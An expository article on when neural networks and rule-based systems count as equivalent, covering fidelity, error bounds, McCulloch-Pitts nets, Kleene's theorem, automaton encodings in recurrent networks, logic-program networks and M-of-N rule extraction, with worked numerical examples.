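# Exact and approximate equivalence between neural networks and rule-based systems

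## What it means for a network and a rule system to be equivalent

A neural network computes its output from numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. A rule-based system computes its output from explicit conditional statements that a person can read one at a time, such as "if the patient has a fever and a rash, order a blood test". Researchers have compared the two for as long as artificial neural networks have existed. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) points out that the 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts that founded the field treated networks as a kind of logical system.

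If a set of rules is equivalent to a network, a person can study the rules instead of the network and use them to predict its output on untested inputs. How well this works depends on what "equivalent" means, and the literature uses the word loosely. It sometimes means agreement on a few hundred test cases and sometimes identical outputs on infinitely many inputs, which testing alone cannot establish.

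### Networks, rules and a two-input example

A feedforward network sends numbers through layers of units in one direction, from input to output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. For a network with one hidden layer, Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, write the computation as

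H = α(xW₁ + b₁),  y = α′(HW₂ + b₂)

where x is the row of inputs, H the outputs of the hidden layer, y the final output, W₁ and W₂ the weights, b₁ and b₂ the biases, and α and α′ the activation functions.

The oldest activation function is a threshold, which makes a unit output 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds some number and 0 otherwise. As LibreTexts' *Perceptrons* explains, moving that number to the other side of the inequality turns it into a bias, so the unit outputs 1 exactly when z, the weighted sum plus bias, is positive. A sigmoid unit replaces the jump with a smooth curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which approaches 0 and 1 without reaching either. A ReLU unit computes max(0, z), so it is off, outputting 0, when z is negative and on, outputting z, when z is positive. An input's activation pattern records which ReLU units are on for that input. Among inputs that share a pattern,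 a ReLU network computes a linear function plus a constant.

Rule-based systems vary more. A decision tree asks a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the input and attaches an output to the end of each path. A finite automaton reads a sequence symbol by symbol and moves between a fixed number of states according to a table. A logic program is a list of if-then statements that a machine uses to derive conclusions. In a fuzzy rule base, conditions like "the temperature is high" hold to a degree between 0 and 1, and a formula combines or compares the rules that apply.

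Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, gives a definition that fits many of these. A rule is a statement φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where φ is a condition on the input x and ψ is a condition on the network's output N(x). The rule applies to the network, and is called sound, if the implication is true for every x. Wurm sorts rules by the conditions they allow. Propositional rules restrict each input to an interval ("x₁ is between 2 and 5"). Oblique rules may compare weighted sums of inputs with a constant. M-of-N rules count how many of N conditions hold.

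A single sigmoid unit with two inputs, weights 2 and 2 and bias −3 is enough to bring out most of the difficulties. It computes

N(x₁, x₂) = σ(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3)

If both inputs are 0, the weighted sum is −3 and the output 0.047. If one input is 1, the sum is −1 and the output 0.269. If both are 1, the sum is 1 and the output 0.731. Now apply a threshold, counting any output above 0.5 as 1 and anything else as 0. The unit then gives 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, which is the logical function AND. (Reverse the signs of the weights and bias and it becomes NAND, the example in LibreTexts.)

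So the unit equals AND, but only on four inputs and only after the threshold discards most of the information in its output. Suppose the inputs may be any numbers between 0 and 1. A natural extension of the rule is "output 1 if both inputs exceed 0.5, otherwise 0", which is still AND on the four original inputs. At (0.6, 0.6) this rule gives 1, but the unit's weighted sum is −0.6 and its output is 0.354, so its label is 0.

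### Grades of agreement

Write N for the network, R for the rule system and D for the domain, the set of inputs over which someone asserts the equivalence. The weakest grade in common use is fidelity, the share of tested inputs x₁, …, xₙ on which the two agree:

fidelity = (1/n) · (number of i for which N(xᵢ) = R(xᵢ))

Fidelity is the usual score for rules that researchers extract from trained networks. It differs from accuracy because rules with perfect fidelity also reproduce the network's mistakes. Fidelity also depends on where the test inputs come from. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), which studies how an attacker can copy a network by querying it, defines fidelity as the probability of agreement when x comes from a stated distribution. For the example unit and the rule "both inputs exceed 0.5", fidelity is 100%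 on the four corner inputs but 87.5% on inputs drawn uniformly from the unit square. The rule gives 1 on a quarter of the square, while the unit gives 1 only on the half of that quarter where x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5, so they disagree on an eighth of the square.

A network and a rule system that agree on every input in a sample may still differ on other inputs, and the differences can be very hard to find by sampling. Jagielski and colleagues describe small networks whose output is zero almost everywhere. A network of depth two and width nine, with three inputs that each take 256 possible values, can be non-zero at only one of the 16.8 million possible input combinations. Someone who queries it a million times will probably conclude that it is constant.

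That construction is a deliberately extreme case, but trained networks do something similar. In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) trained networks to recognise, among other things, the vertices of a graph that have exactly one outgoing edge, or exactly two. Two of the networks made no errors on the validation and test data but had learned a different rule, which also required a non-red vertex somewhere in the graph, so they miss the correct vertices when every vertex is red.

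The remaining grades quantify over the whole domain. One of them bounds the error:

‖N(x) − R(x)‖ < ε  for every x in D

With several outputs, one has to choose how to measure the distance, for instance by the largest difference in any output. Eleftheriadis and colleagues define this relation and the next two for pairs of networks, but the definitions apply unchanged to a network and a rule system. They note that this first relation is not always transitive, so it need not be an equivalence relation in the mathematical sense. For example, if ε = 0.1 and three constant functions have values 0, 0.06 and 0.12, the middle function is within ε of the other two, but those two are more than ε apart. Someone who simplifies a rule system in ten steps, each within ε of the last, can therefore end up almost 10ε from the network.

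On the four corner inputs, the unit's raw output is within 0.27 of AND's value of 0 or 1. Multiplying the weights and bias by ten reduces this error to about 0.00005, though no finite weights can eliminate it. Over the whole unit square, however, the same change raises the worst error from 0.73 to nearly 1. This error occurs just above the point (0.5, 0.5), where the rule gives 1 but the original unit outputs about 0.27 and the rescaled unit almost 0.

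For a classifier, people often care only about which class comes out on top:

argmax N(x) = argmax R(x)  for every x in D

where argmax picks the position of the largest output. In an example from Eleftheriadis and colleagues, the output vectors (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.6, 0.15) count as the same, since both favour the middle class. With a single output, a threshold does the job of argmax. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) recommends the error bound for regression, where the output is a quantity, and the same-label condition for classification. Neither implies the other. The outputs (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) are very close and carry different labels, whereas the example unit has exactly AND's labels on the corner inputs and numbers that are well off.

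Then there is equality of the numbers themselves:

N(x) = R(x)  for every x in D

Jagielski and colleagues call this functional equivalence and observe that it yields a fidelity of 1 on every distribution of inputs. This standard is hard for rules to meet. Wurm calls a set of rules exhaustive if it leaves at most one possible output for each input, and proves that no finite set of propositional, oblique or M-of-N rules can be exhaustive for a ReLU network unless the network computes a constant. Wurm's proof uses a small box of inputs inside which the output varies linearly and each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere. Shifting the inputs slightly within the box before they enter the network changes the function, but every resulting output is one the network already gave somewhere in the box, so every rule still holds.

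The theorem depends on Wurm's definition, in which the conclusion ψ may mention only the output. If the conclusion may also mention the input, a rule can determine the output exactly, as "if x is positive, the output is x" does for a single ReLU unit. Most rule systems that exactly match a network on a continuous domain use rules of this kind, whose conclusions are formulas where a person might expect a fixed answer.

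Equality of outputs is silent about the mechanism, the intermediate steps by which the network gets from input to output. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, state a condition for that too. Let τ be a mapping that translates the network's internal values h into the variables of an algorithm. The mapping is consistent if it makes no difference whether one runs a step of the network and then translates, or translates first and then runs the algorithm's step:

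τ(network step(h)) = algorithm step(τ(h))

By this standard, the AND unit fits one algorithm better than another, even though both give the same outputs on all four input pairs. The first algorithm counts the inputs that are 1 and outputs 1 if the count is two. The unit's weighted sums of −3, −1 and 1 correspond directly to counts of 0, 1 and 2. The second algorithm is a decision tree that checks x₁, stops with output 0 if x₁ is 0, and otherwise checks x₂. On (0, 1) the tree stops after checking x₁, but on (1, 0) it checks both inputs. The weighted sum is −1 in both cases, so it cannot show which of the two happened.

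### Results about classes and results about single networks

Some theorems cover every network of a given kind. D'Avila Garcez and Odense use the word "equivalence" only for theorems showing that every network in the class, whatever its weights, is exactly a knowledge base of some logic, and that every knowledge base of that logic is a network in the class. Their classic example pairs Hopfield networks with penalty logic. A Hopfield network's interconnected units settle into states of low "energy". In penalty logic, each sentence has a weight, and the penalty of an interpretation is the sum of the weights of the sentences it violates. The interpretations with the lowest penalty are the models of the knowledge base. Every energy function corresponds to a penalty-logic knowledge base, and every such knowledge base corresponds to an energy function. Many results about whole classes of networks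 hold in only one direction, from networks to rules or from rules to networks.

A network-level result concerns one network with its actual weights. For an accepted network C, Hara and Watanabe establish two equalities,

C(A, x) = ψ(A, x) = φ(A, x)

for every structure A in the domain (a family tree or a graph, say) and every object or pair of objects x in it. Here ψ is a formula that a program extracts from the trained weights and φ is the rule that the network was supposed to learn. The equality of C and ψ makes the formula a faithful description of the network; the equality of ψ and φ makes the network correct. An extracted formula can pass the first check and fail the second, and then it is a faithful description of a network that learned the wrong thing.

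Changing a network's weights can break a network-level equivalence but not a class-level one. For example, it is a class-level fact that every thresholded unit with 0-or-1 inputs equals some logical formula, which is easy to show by listing the unit's output for each combination of inputs. It is a network-level fact that the unit with weights 2 and 2 and bias −3 equals AND. If further training moves the bias to −1, the unit computes OR instead. The class-level theorem still holds, but it doesn't specify which formula the unit equals, which is normally what someone wants to know.

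A class-level theorem also does not always come with a usable translation. D'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that a one-to-one match can be proved without showing how to turn a given network into its knowledge base. Listing all input combinations is a translation, but a unit with 30 inputs has more than a billion of them. Kuncheva (2000) raises a related problem in her own field in *How Good Are Fuzzy If-Then Classifiers?* She proves that two fuzzy rules can reproduce any boundary between two classes in the plane of the form x₂ = f(x₁), but notes that building the rules requires knowing f, so one might as well use f directly.

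### What an equivalence claim has to specify

Whether the AND unit is equivalent to its rule depends on which inputs we allow, which output we look at, and how the computer rounds. If an equivalent rule system exists, we also want to know how many rules it has and what vocabulary they use.

The most important choice is the set of inputs on which the network and the rules must agree. The rule "both inputs exceed 0.5" matches the unit exactly on the four corners of the unit square. Over the whole square it is wrong one time in eight, but only when both inputs exceed 0.5, so the weaker rule "if either input is at most 0.5, the output is 0" is still sound there. The weaker rule fails on the whole plane, because the unit's output at (0, 2) is 0.731. For networks that read sequences or graphs, the corresponding choice is which input sizes to cover. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) contrasts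 computer-assisted proofs about a trained transformer, which fix the size of its input, with a proof about a recurrent network for addition that holds for numbers of every length. The second proof is written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

Most equality proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. Suppose the example unit receives the inputs 1 and 0.5 + 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.50000006), both of which the common 32-bit number format stores exactly. The true weighted sum, including the bias, is 2⁻²³, which is positive, so the label should be 1. A computer that adds the two weighted inputs first gets 3 + 2⁻²³, which the format cannot represent, and rounds it to 3. Subtracting 3 then leaves 0, so the label is 0. The computer would have produced the correct label if it had combined the bias with the second weighted input before adding the first.

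Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example of a rounding discrepancy that arises without a threshold. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. They add that such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that network verifiers produce. Hara and Watanabe accordingly limit their proofs to exact real arithmetic, and say that covering the program that runs would require bounds on the rounding errors, particularly near decision thresholds.

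A more expressive rule vocabulary can reduce the number of rules needed. On the unit square, the thresholded unit equals one oblique rule, "output 1 if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5". Propositional rules can only approximate this diagonal boundary with rectangles. With n rectangles, the disagreement shrinks to 1/(8n) of the square, so ten rules reach a fidelity of 98.75%, but no finite number matches the unit exactly. If the inputs come in steps of 0.1, however, five such rules match it exactly, and steps of 0.01 require fifty.

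Two fuzzy rules are enough for the whole square. Let a value x be "high" to degree 2x/3 and "low" to degree 1 − 2x/3, and let "and" take the smaller of two degrees. Then "if both inputs are high, output 1" applies more strongly than "if both inputs are low, output 0" exactly when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5. The rules are very short and use nearly ordinary words, but the words no longer have their usual meanings. An input of 1, the largest possible, is high only to degree two thirds, and a reader who takes "high" in its usual sense will wrongly expect an output of 1 at (0.6, 0.6).

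Kuncheva found the same problem in bigger systems. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new case the class of the most similar stored case. Her fuzzy equivalent needs a separate label on every input for each stored case, but people can follow perhaps three or five labels. In common designs, a fuzzy classifier that contains every possible combination of labels becomes a lookup table.

If a rule must match the unit's raw output on the whole square, there is little choice of rule. The obvious one is "the output is σ(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3)", which restates the network. In a 2002 paper on interpreting networks through fuzzy rules, Castro, Mantas and Benítez described the general choice between a simpler system that approximates the network and an exact restatement that is as complex as the network, and they chose the exact restatement.

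This choice is separate from the choice between extracting rules from a finished network and designing a network to be readable from the start, because extracted rules can also be exact. *NN2Rules* (2022) decomposes trained networks completely, and its full list of rules has 100% fidelity by construction. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) holds that the formula of a suitably built network is an exact reading of it, but goes too far in claiming that extraction after training leaves an irreducible gap. *NN2Rules* still faces the dilemma of 2002, because a shorter selection from its list is easier to read but agrees with the network less often, though the first few rules already account for most of the agreement.

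The dilemma can be avoided if the claim is about labels. One of Hara and Watanabe's networks decides whether a person in a family tree has a father. Its raw output lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for people without one and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for people with one. Rules that reproduced these exact values would not be useful, because the label depends only on the sign. A single rule, "there is a y who is the father of x", predicts the sign correctly for every family tree in the domain, however large.

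## Networks built from rules, 1943 to 1999

The easiest way to build a network equivalent to a rule is to start with the rule and choose weights that fit it. Most of the early equivalence results use this method. Together, these class-level results cover logical expressions, finite automata and logic programs.

### Logical expressions as threshold units

*A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) models the nervous system as a net of neurons with fixed connections, where each neuron either fires or does not fire at each tick of a common clock. A neuron fires at time t if enough of its excitatory inputs fired at time t − 1 and none of its inhibitory inputs did.

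A single neuron of this kind can compute simple logical functions. A neuron with two excitatory inputs computes OR if one active input is enough to fire it. If it needs both, it computes AND. A neuron with an excitatory input p and an inhibitory input q computes "p and not q", and a neuron with a single input repeats that input one step later. McCulloch and Pitts build larger expressions by chaining these four nets.

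Their worked example is an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment produces a feeling of heat, whereas a longer touch just feels cold. If W and C stand for the firing of a warmth receptor and a cold receptor, they require two further neurons to obey

heat(t) = W(t−1) or [C(t−3) and not C(t−2)]

cold(t) = C(t−2) and C(t−1)

The net needs two helper neurons. Neuron a repeats C one step later, and neuron b fires if a fired and C did not. The heat neuron fires if W or b fired, and the cold neuron fires if a and C both fired. If C fires only at time 1, then a fires at time 2, b at time 3 and the heat neuron at time 4. If C fires at times 1 and 2, the cold neuron fires at time 3. But b then fires at time 4 and the heat neuron at time 5, even though McCulloch and Pitts describe the longer touch as producing only cold. This small error about the illusion comes from the formulas,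 which the net matches exactly.

The general theorems cover nets without loops. Each neuron in such a net has an equivalent logical expression, and every expression that is false when all its parts are false has an equivalent net. The condition excludes "not p" on its own because a neuron with no active input cannot fire, although a modern unit with a positive bias can. The net may need several steps to produce its answer, so the equivalence allows for a delay. Whether an inhibitory input vetoes firing outright or only raises the threshold, as a negative weight does, affects only the timing.

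A neuron's expression lists every group of excitatory inputs just large enough to fire it, joined by "or", and adds the condition that no inhibitory input fires. The expression is exact but can be very long. A neuron that fires when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are active needs 184,756 groups, although an M-of-N rule describes it in one line.

McCulloch and Pitts did not think a formal equivalence explains how a brain works. For instance, they showed that a net whose connections change through learning has an equivalent net with fixed connections and extra loops. But they wrote that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation", because they took real learning to be a lasting change in the neurons themselves.

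### Loops and regular languages

In a net with loops, a signal can circulate forever, so the output may depend on something that happened arbitrarily long ago. McCulloch and Pitts treated this case too, but the logician Stephen Kleene found that part of their paper obscure and started afresh. *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (Kleene, 1951), a RAND Corporation memorandum published in revised form in 1956, shows that the sets of input histories a net can recognise by firing a particular neuron are the regular languages. These are sets of strings that one can describe by starting with single symbols and using three operations a finite number of times: choosing between alternatives, putting one piece after another, and repeating a piece any number of times.

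One half of the proof starts from the net. With k inner neurons, it has at most 2ᵏ internal states, and its next state depends only on its present state and the input, so it is a finite automaton. *Regular Languages and Finite Automata* (Leung, 2010) reproduces Kleene's argument, by induction on the number of states, that finite automata recognise only regular languages. Cutting every path from state a to state b at each visit to a leaves pieces that don't pass through a between their endpoints. These pieces use one state fewer, so by the induction hypothesis a regular expression describes them. Repeating and joining the pieces gives an expression for all the paths from a to b.

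The other half builds a net from an expression. For a condition on a fixed stretch of recent input, Kleene assigns one neuron to each input pattern that satisfies the condition and joins these neurons with an OR. He then shows how to combine nets for each of the three operations. The finished net signals two steps after the string ends, if it starts in the right state. Kleene points out that the construction is wasteful. In one of his examples, with two inputs over three moments, 40 of the 64 possible patterns satisfy the condition, but a much smaller net detects the same condition.

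The theorem also shows that these nets cannot recognise the strings with equally many 0s and 1s. A net with k inner neurons has 2ᵏ states, but there are 2ᵏ + 1 strings made only of 1s with lengths from 0 to 2ᵏ, so two of them must leave the net in the same state. If each is then followed by as many 0s as the shorter one has 1s, the net gives both the same answer, although only one has equally many 0s and 1s.

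Parity, by contrast, is regular. Among Kleene's examples is the event that an input has fired an odd number of times. The automaton has two states, even and odd. Reading a 1 switches the state and reading a 0 leaves it alone. A single threshold unit cannot compute the next state, which is the exclusive-or of the present state and the input, but two units can:

A = 1 if x − A′ − B′ − 0.5 > 0, otherwise 0

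B = 1 if −x + A′ + B′ − 0.5 > 0, otherwise 0

Here x is the symbol being read, and A′ and B′ are the outputs from the previous step. Unit A fires if a 1 arrives in the even state, and B fires if a 0 arrives in the odd state. The new state is odd if either unit fires. On the string 1011 the network runs as follows:

| Symbol read | Sum for A | Sum for B | A | B | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
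| (start) | | | 0 | 0 | even |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 | odd |
| 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | odd |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | even |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 | odd |

The string has three 1s, so "odd" is correct. Induction on the length of the string proves that the network is correct on every string. The proof only needs to check one step from each of the three reachable pairs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) with each symbol, which makes six cases. The network also goes through the automaton's steps, in that it meets the consistency condition of Méloux and colleagues with A + B as the translation of its state.

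### Automata in smooth units

The usual training methods follow the slope of the error, so they do not suit threshold units, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. They work with sigmoid units, but sigmoid outputs are never exactly 0 or 1. In a network with loops, these small deviations feed into the next step, and over a long input string they could in principle build up until the network's states can no longer be told apart.

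Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that large enough weights prevent this. Their network has one neuron for each state of the automaton, one input for each symbol, and a response neuron that signals whether to accept the string. Each weight multiplies the product of a state neuron and an input, so it acts only when the network reads that symbol. The recipe uses a single number H:

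- the weight from state j to state i on symbol k is +H if k takes the automaton from j to i
- the weight from state j to itself on symbol k is −H if k takes the automaton out of j
- the weight from state j to the response neuron on symbol k is +H if k leads from j to an accepting state, and −H otherwise
- all other weights are 0, and every bias is −H/2

The network accepts the string if the response neuron ends above 0.5. For an automaton with 100 states and two symbols, this construction takes 101 neurons and at most 600 weights. An earlier construction by Frasconi and colleagues, which doesn't use products, needs up to 698 neurons.

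For parity, let E and O be the neurons for even and odd. Reading a 0 gives

E ← σ(H(E − ½)),  O ← σ(H(O − ½))

and reading a 1 gives

E ← σ(H(O − E − ½)),  O ← σ(H(E − O − ½))

Suppose the network starts in the even state, with E = 1 and O = 0, and H = 4. Each 0 should leave the state unchanged, but E falls from 1 to 0.881, 0.821, 0.783, 0.756 and 0.736, while O rises by the same amounts. If a 1 follows the fourth 0, the response neuron outputs 0.513 and the network correctly accepts. If the 1 follows the fifth 0 instead, the output is 0.472 and the network wrongly rejects, because E and O have drifted too close together.

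Whether the values drift over repeated steps depends on the fixed points of σ(H(x − ½)), which the function returns unchanged. At x = ½ the slope is H/4. If H is at most 4, ½ is the only fixed point, and repeated steps move every value towards it. If H is larger, there are two more fixed points, one on each side of ½, and each attracts the values on its side. At H = 8 they are about 0.021 and 0.979.

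An H just above 4 is still not enough, because reading a 1 subtracts the low signal from the high one. At H = 5 the parity network is correct on strings of any length that contain only 0s or only 1s. On a string that alternates between 0 and 1, however, the high signal gradually falls, and the network makes an error after about thirty symbols.

At H = 8 the network is correct on every string, which can be proved by induction. At the start, the high neuron is at least 0.973 and the low one at most 0.022. If these bounds hold before a step, they also hold after it: after a 0, the high neuron is at least 0.977 and the low one at most 0.0214, and after a 1, the new high value is at least 0.9736 and the new low value is below 0.0001. The response neuron is above 0.97 whenever the automaton accepts and below 0.0001 whenever it rejects. The bounds on the high and low neurons leave a margin of about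 0.0006, far more than the rounding error of a step in 32-bit arithmetic, so the proof also covers ordinary computers.

In larger automata, many neurons may feed into one, and their low signals add up. Omlin and Giles therefore bound the low signals by the lowest fixed point of σ(H(nx − ½)), where n is the number of states, and then bound the high signals given that level of interference. With H = 8, a low fixed point exists if two neurons feed in but not if four do. A cruder calculation shows that some H always works. If every low signal is at most 1/(4n) and every high signal is at least 1 − 1/(4n), the low signals together contribute at most H/4 to any neuron's input, which leaves a margin of at least H/4 on the correct side of zero. The signals then stay within these bounds at the next step if H is at least 4 ln(4n). This weight is about 24 for 100 states and grows only logarithmically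 with the number of states.

In practice, much smaller weights are often enough. Omlin and Giles encoded a random 100-state automaton in a network and ran the network on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each. It made no errors once H exceeded 6.3. The theory suggests that H should grow with the size of the automaton, but Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that it hardly changed for random automata of 10, 100 and 1,000 states. H did grow for extreme automata, where very many states lead to the same state on the same symbol.

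The labels are exactly equivalent on an infinite domain, even though the state values are only approximate. With a large H, each step shrinks the error from the previous step, so errors don't accumulate as they usually do in a long computation. At H = 8, the slope near 0.979 is about 0.17, so on a run of 0s a small deviation shrinks by about five sixths at every symbol. The threshold on the response neuron then removes the remaining error.

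A fuzzy automaton has no such threshold. It can be in several states at once, each to a degree between 0 and 1, and the degrees are part of the answer. Giles, Omlin and Thornber (1999), in *Equivalence in Knowledge Representation*, extend the construction to this case by giving each neuron an adjustable output range. If a transition has weight θ, the target neuron computes

θ / (1 + exp(H(θ − 2x)/(2θ)))

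which levels off at 0 and θ. Scaling x by θ turns this back into θ times the ordinary sigmoid, so the fixed points scale too and most of the earlier analysis carries over. Two transitions on the same symbol may lead into one state with different weights, in which case a single neuron would need two ranges at once. Giles and colleagues remove such conflicts beforehand by splitting the state into copies, which makes the automaton larger.

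Their theorem guarantees that, for strings of any length, only the neurons of occupied states rise above half their range. Its conditions depend on the smallest and largest transition weights because a neuron with range 1 switches on only if its input exceeds 0.5, so a state held to degree 0.3 cannot activate it. The network's raw outputs approximate the degrees but never equal them. In a simulation with 100 states and transition weights in steps of 0.1, the errors became smaller as H increased. If every error is below 0.05, rounding to the nearest tenth recovers the exact degrees.

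### Logic programs

The natural network for a logic program has a unit for each fact. Take the program

rain

wet ← rain

slippery ← wet and not gritted

One step of a logic program turns a list of which facts are currently true into a new list. A fact is true in the new list if and only if some clause concludes it and all of that clause's conditions held in the old list. Hölldobler and Kalinke showed in 1994 how to compute this step exactly with threshold units. *Logic Programs and Connectionist Networks*, by Hitzler, Hölldobler and Seda, restates the result along with its extensions.

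The network has an input unit and an output unit for each fact, and a hidden unit for each clause. A hidden unit receives weight +1 from each condition that must be true and −1 from each condition that must be false. If p conditions must be true, it fires when its sum exceeds p − ½. An output unit fires if the hidden unit for at least one of its clauses fires. A reader can therefore read the program from the hidden layer, which is rarely possible in large networks.

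The hidden layer is necessary. Hitzler and colleagues prove this with a program in which A follows from B, from C and D together, or from E and F together. If a single threshold unit could compute A, the weights of C and D would have to add up to at least its threshold, and so would the weights of E and F. The four weights would then total at least twice the threshold. But neither the pair C and E nor the pair D and F may fire the unit, so the same four weights would also have to total less than twice the threshold, which is a contradiction.

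If the outputs feed back into the inputs, the network repeats the step. In the example, everything starts false, then "rain" becomes true, then "wet", then "slippery", and then nothing changes. A network always stops changing if its program is acyclic, meaning that each fact can be given a whole-number level so that every conclusion has a higher level than its conditions. The program "p ← not p" is not acyclic, and its network switches p on and off forever.

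Programs with variables are harder. The clauses

even(0)

even(X+1) ← not even(X)

stand for infinitely many clauses without variables, one for each number, and they concern infinitely many ground facts: even(0), even(1), even(2) and so on. A finite network cannot have a unit for each. It can, however, pack all the truth values into one real number. Let b₀, b₁, b₂, … be 1 or 0 according to whether each fact is true, and let

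x = b₀/4 + b₁/16 + b₂/64 + …

One step of the program then becomes a function from one real number to another. For this program the function is 1/3 − x/4, which a single linear unit happens to compute exactly. The function's fixed point is 4/15, which encodes that even(0), even(2), even(4) and so on are true.

Most programs are harder to represent. For example, the clause "p(X+2) ← p(X) and p(X+1)" takes the AND of every neighbouring pair of digits in the infinite sequence. A network of threshold or ReLU units computes a function with finitely many linear pieces, so some pieces must contain numbers that share their first digits but have any combination of later digits. A linear function adds up the separate effects of the digits, whereas in an AND the effect of one digit depends on the other. Therefore, no finite network of this type can match the program on all its inputs under this encoding.

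Hitzler and colleagues approximate the step function using Funahashi's theorem that a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set to within any chosen error. The step function is continuous if the program is acyclic and each ground fact has its own level, a case that researchers had settled by 1999. If two lists of truth values first differ at one level, then after a step they can differ only at higher levels, and the distance between their codes at least halves. Because errors shrink here too, a network that approximates one step to within ε stays within 2ε of the true sequence, however many steps it runs.

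If the error is less than 4⁻ⁿ/3, the first n truth values can be read off correctly. The approximation can therefore be exact for any finite list of facts chosen in advance, but the required precision grows very fast with the length of the list. Ten facts already require an error below about 0.0000003, and a 32-bit number has room for only about twelve truth values encoded this way. Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler (2007) later reported experiments in which networks for programs with variables were feasible.

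### From construction to training

All these networks equal or approximate their rules because someone chose the weights for that purpose. They don't show whether a network that learns its weights from data would do the same. Omlin and Giles call their theorem "only a proof of existence" and do not claim that training can find such weights. They did the work partly because trained recurrent networks often classify long strings worse than short ones. Giles and colleagues likewise warn that networks trained to imitate fuzzy automata may become unstable on long inputs.

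Omlin and Giles designed their method so that a network could start with partly known rules, then learn the rest and correct mistakes in the rules through training. They prove that a network containing a complete automaton still makes the automaton's decisions if all its remaining weights take random values within a small enough range. But training can move the weights outside that range, where the theorem no longer applies.

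*First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* reports on networks that were trained only on short strings and often classified every test string correctly, at lengths of up to 1,000. But the parity network with H = 5 would also pass any number of such tests if the strings were all 0s or all 1s. To show that a trained network is equivalent to an automaton, one has to find the automaton in the network's weights or behaviour and then prove that the two agree on every string.

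## Rules extracted from trained networks since 1988

Training a neural network only adjusts its weights, so anyone who wants rules has to extract them from the trained network. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces the practice to 1988, when Gallant built expert systems around neural networks and wrote a routine that extracted if-then rules to explain their inferences. Many methods followed in the 1990s. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, reports that interest then declined and has recently revived. The rules usually only approximate the network, because an exact set would be too long to read or take too much computation to find.

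Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed the classification that many later surveys follow. It has five dimensions:

- the form of the rules, such as propositional, fuzzy or first-order
- translucency, meaning how far the method looks inside the network
- portability, meaning whether the method needs a special kind of network or training
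- the quality of the rules
- the computational cost of extracting them

Translucency, the extent to which a method uses the network's internal structure, has become the most popular of these criteria. Decompositional methods find rules for each hidden and output unit and then chain them together. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and use only its outputs. Eclectic methods use its internal structure but produce rules that run directly from inputs to outputs. Another criterion, quality, covers accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility (usually the number of rules and of conditions per rule) and consistency (whether repeated training runs lead to rules that give the same answers on test examples).

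### Reading rules from the weights

*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) presents the M-of-N method, which is decompositional. Towell and Shavlik start with a rough set of rules from a textbook, build a network from it, train the network on examples, and extract the corrected rules. Each rule conclusion has its own unit at the start, so the extracted rules come with names as long as training has not changed what the units stand for.

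The method also assumes that every unit's output is close to 0 or 1. A link then carries either its full weight or nothing, and a unit fires if the weights of its active links add up to more than its threshold. Earlier methods searched for every set of links sufficient to fire the unit, but the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of links. Towell and Shavlik noticed that many of the resulting rules were variants of a single M-of-N rule. Their method looks for such rules directly:

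1. Sort each unit's links into clusters of similar weight, merging clusters until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Replace every weight in a cluster with the cluster's average.
3. Delete clusters that cannot change whether the unit fires, and also clusters that no training example needs for its correct classification.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, using a steeper activation function.
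5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with the threshold.
6. Turn the weighted counts into plain M-of-N rules, unless that would take more than five rules for one unit.

Steps 5 and 6 are exact, but the rules describe a network that earlier steps have altered. In Towell and Shavlik's example, a unit has seven links, which averaging turns into four of weight 1.1 and three of weight 6.1. If the threshold is 11, one heavy link and all four light ones fall short at 10.5, while two heavy links alone exceed it at 12.2. The light links therefore never affect whether the unit activates, and the unit becomes the rule "at least 2 of the 3 heavy inputs".

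Whether this rule matches the original unit depends on the weights before averaging. If the three heavy weights were 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2, the rule is right on all 128 combinations of inputs. If the threshold were 12.15 instead, the two lightest heavy links, which add up to 12.1, would not fire the original unit on their own. After averaging, they add up to 12.2 and would fire it, so the rule would be wrong on one of the 128 combinations. Retraining the threshold cannot fix this, because after averaging all three pairs of heavy links have the same total weight.

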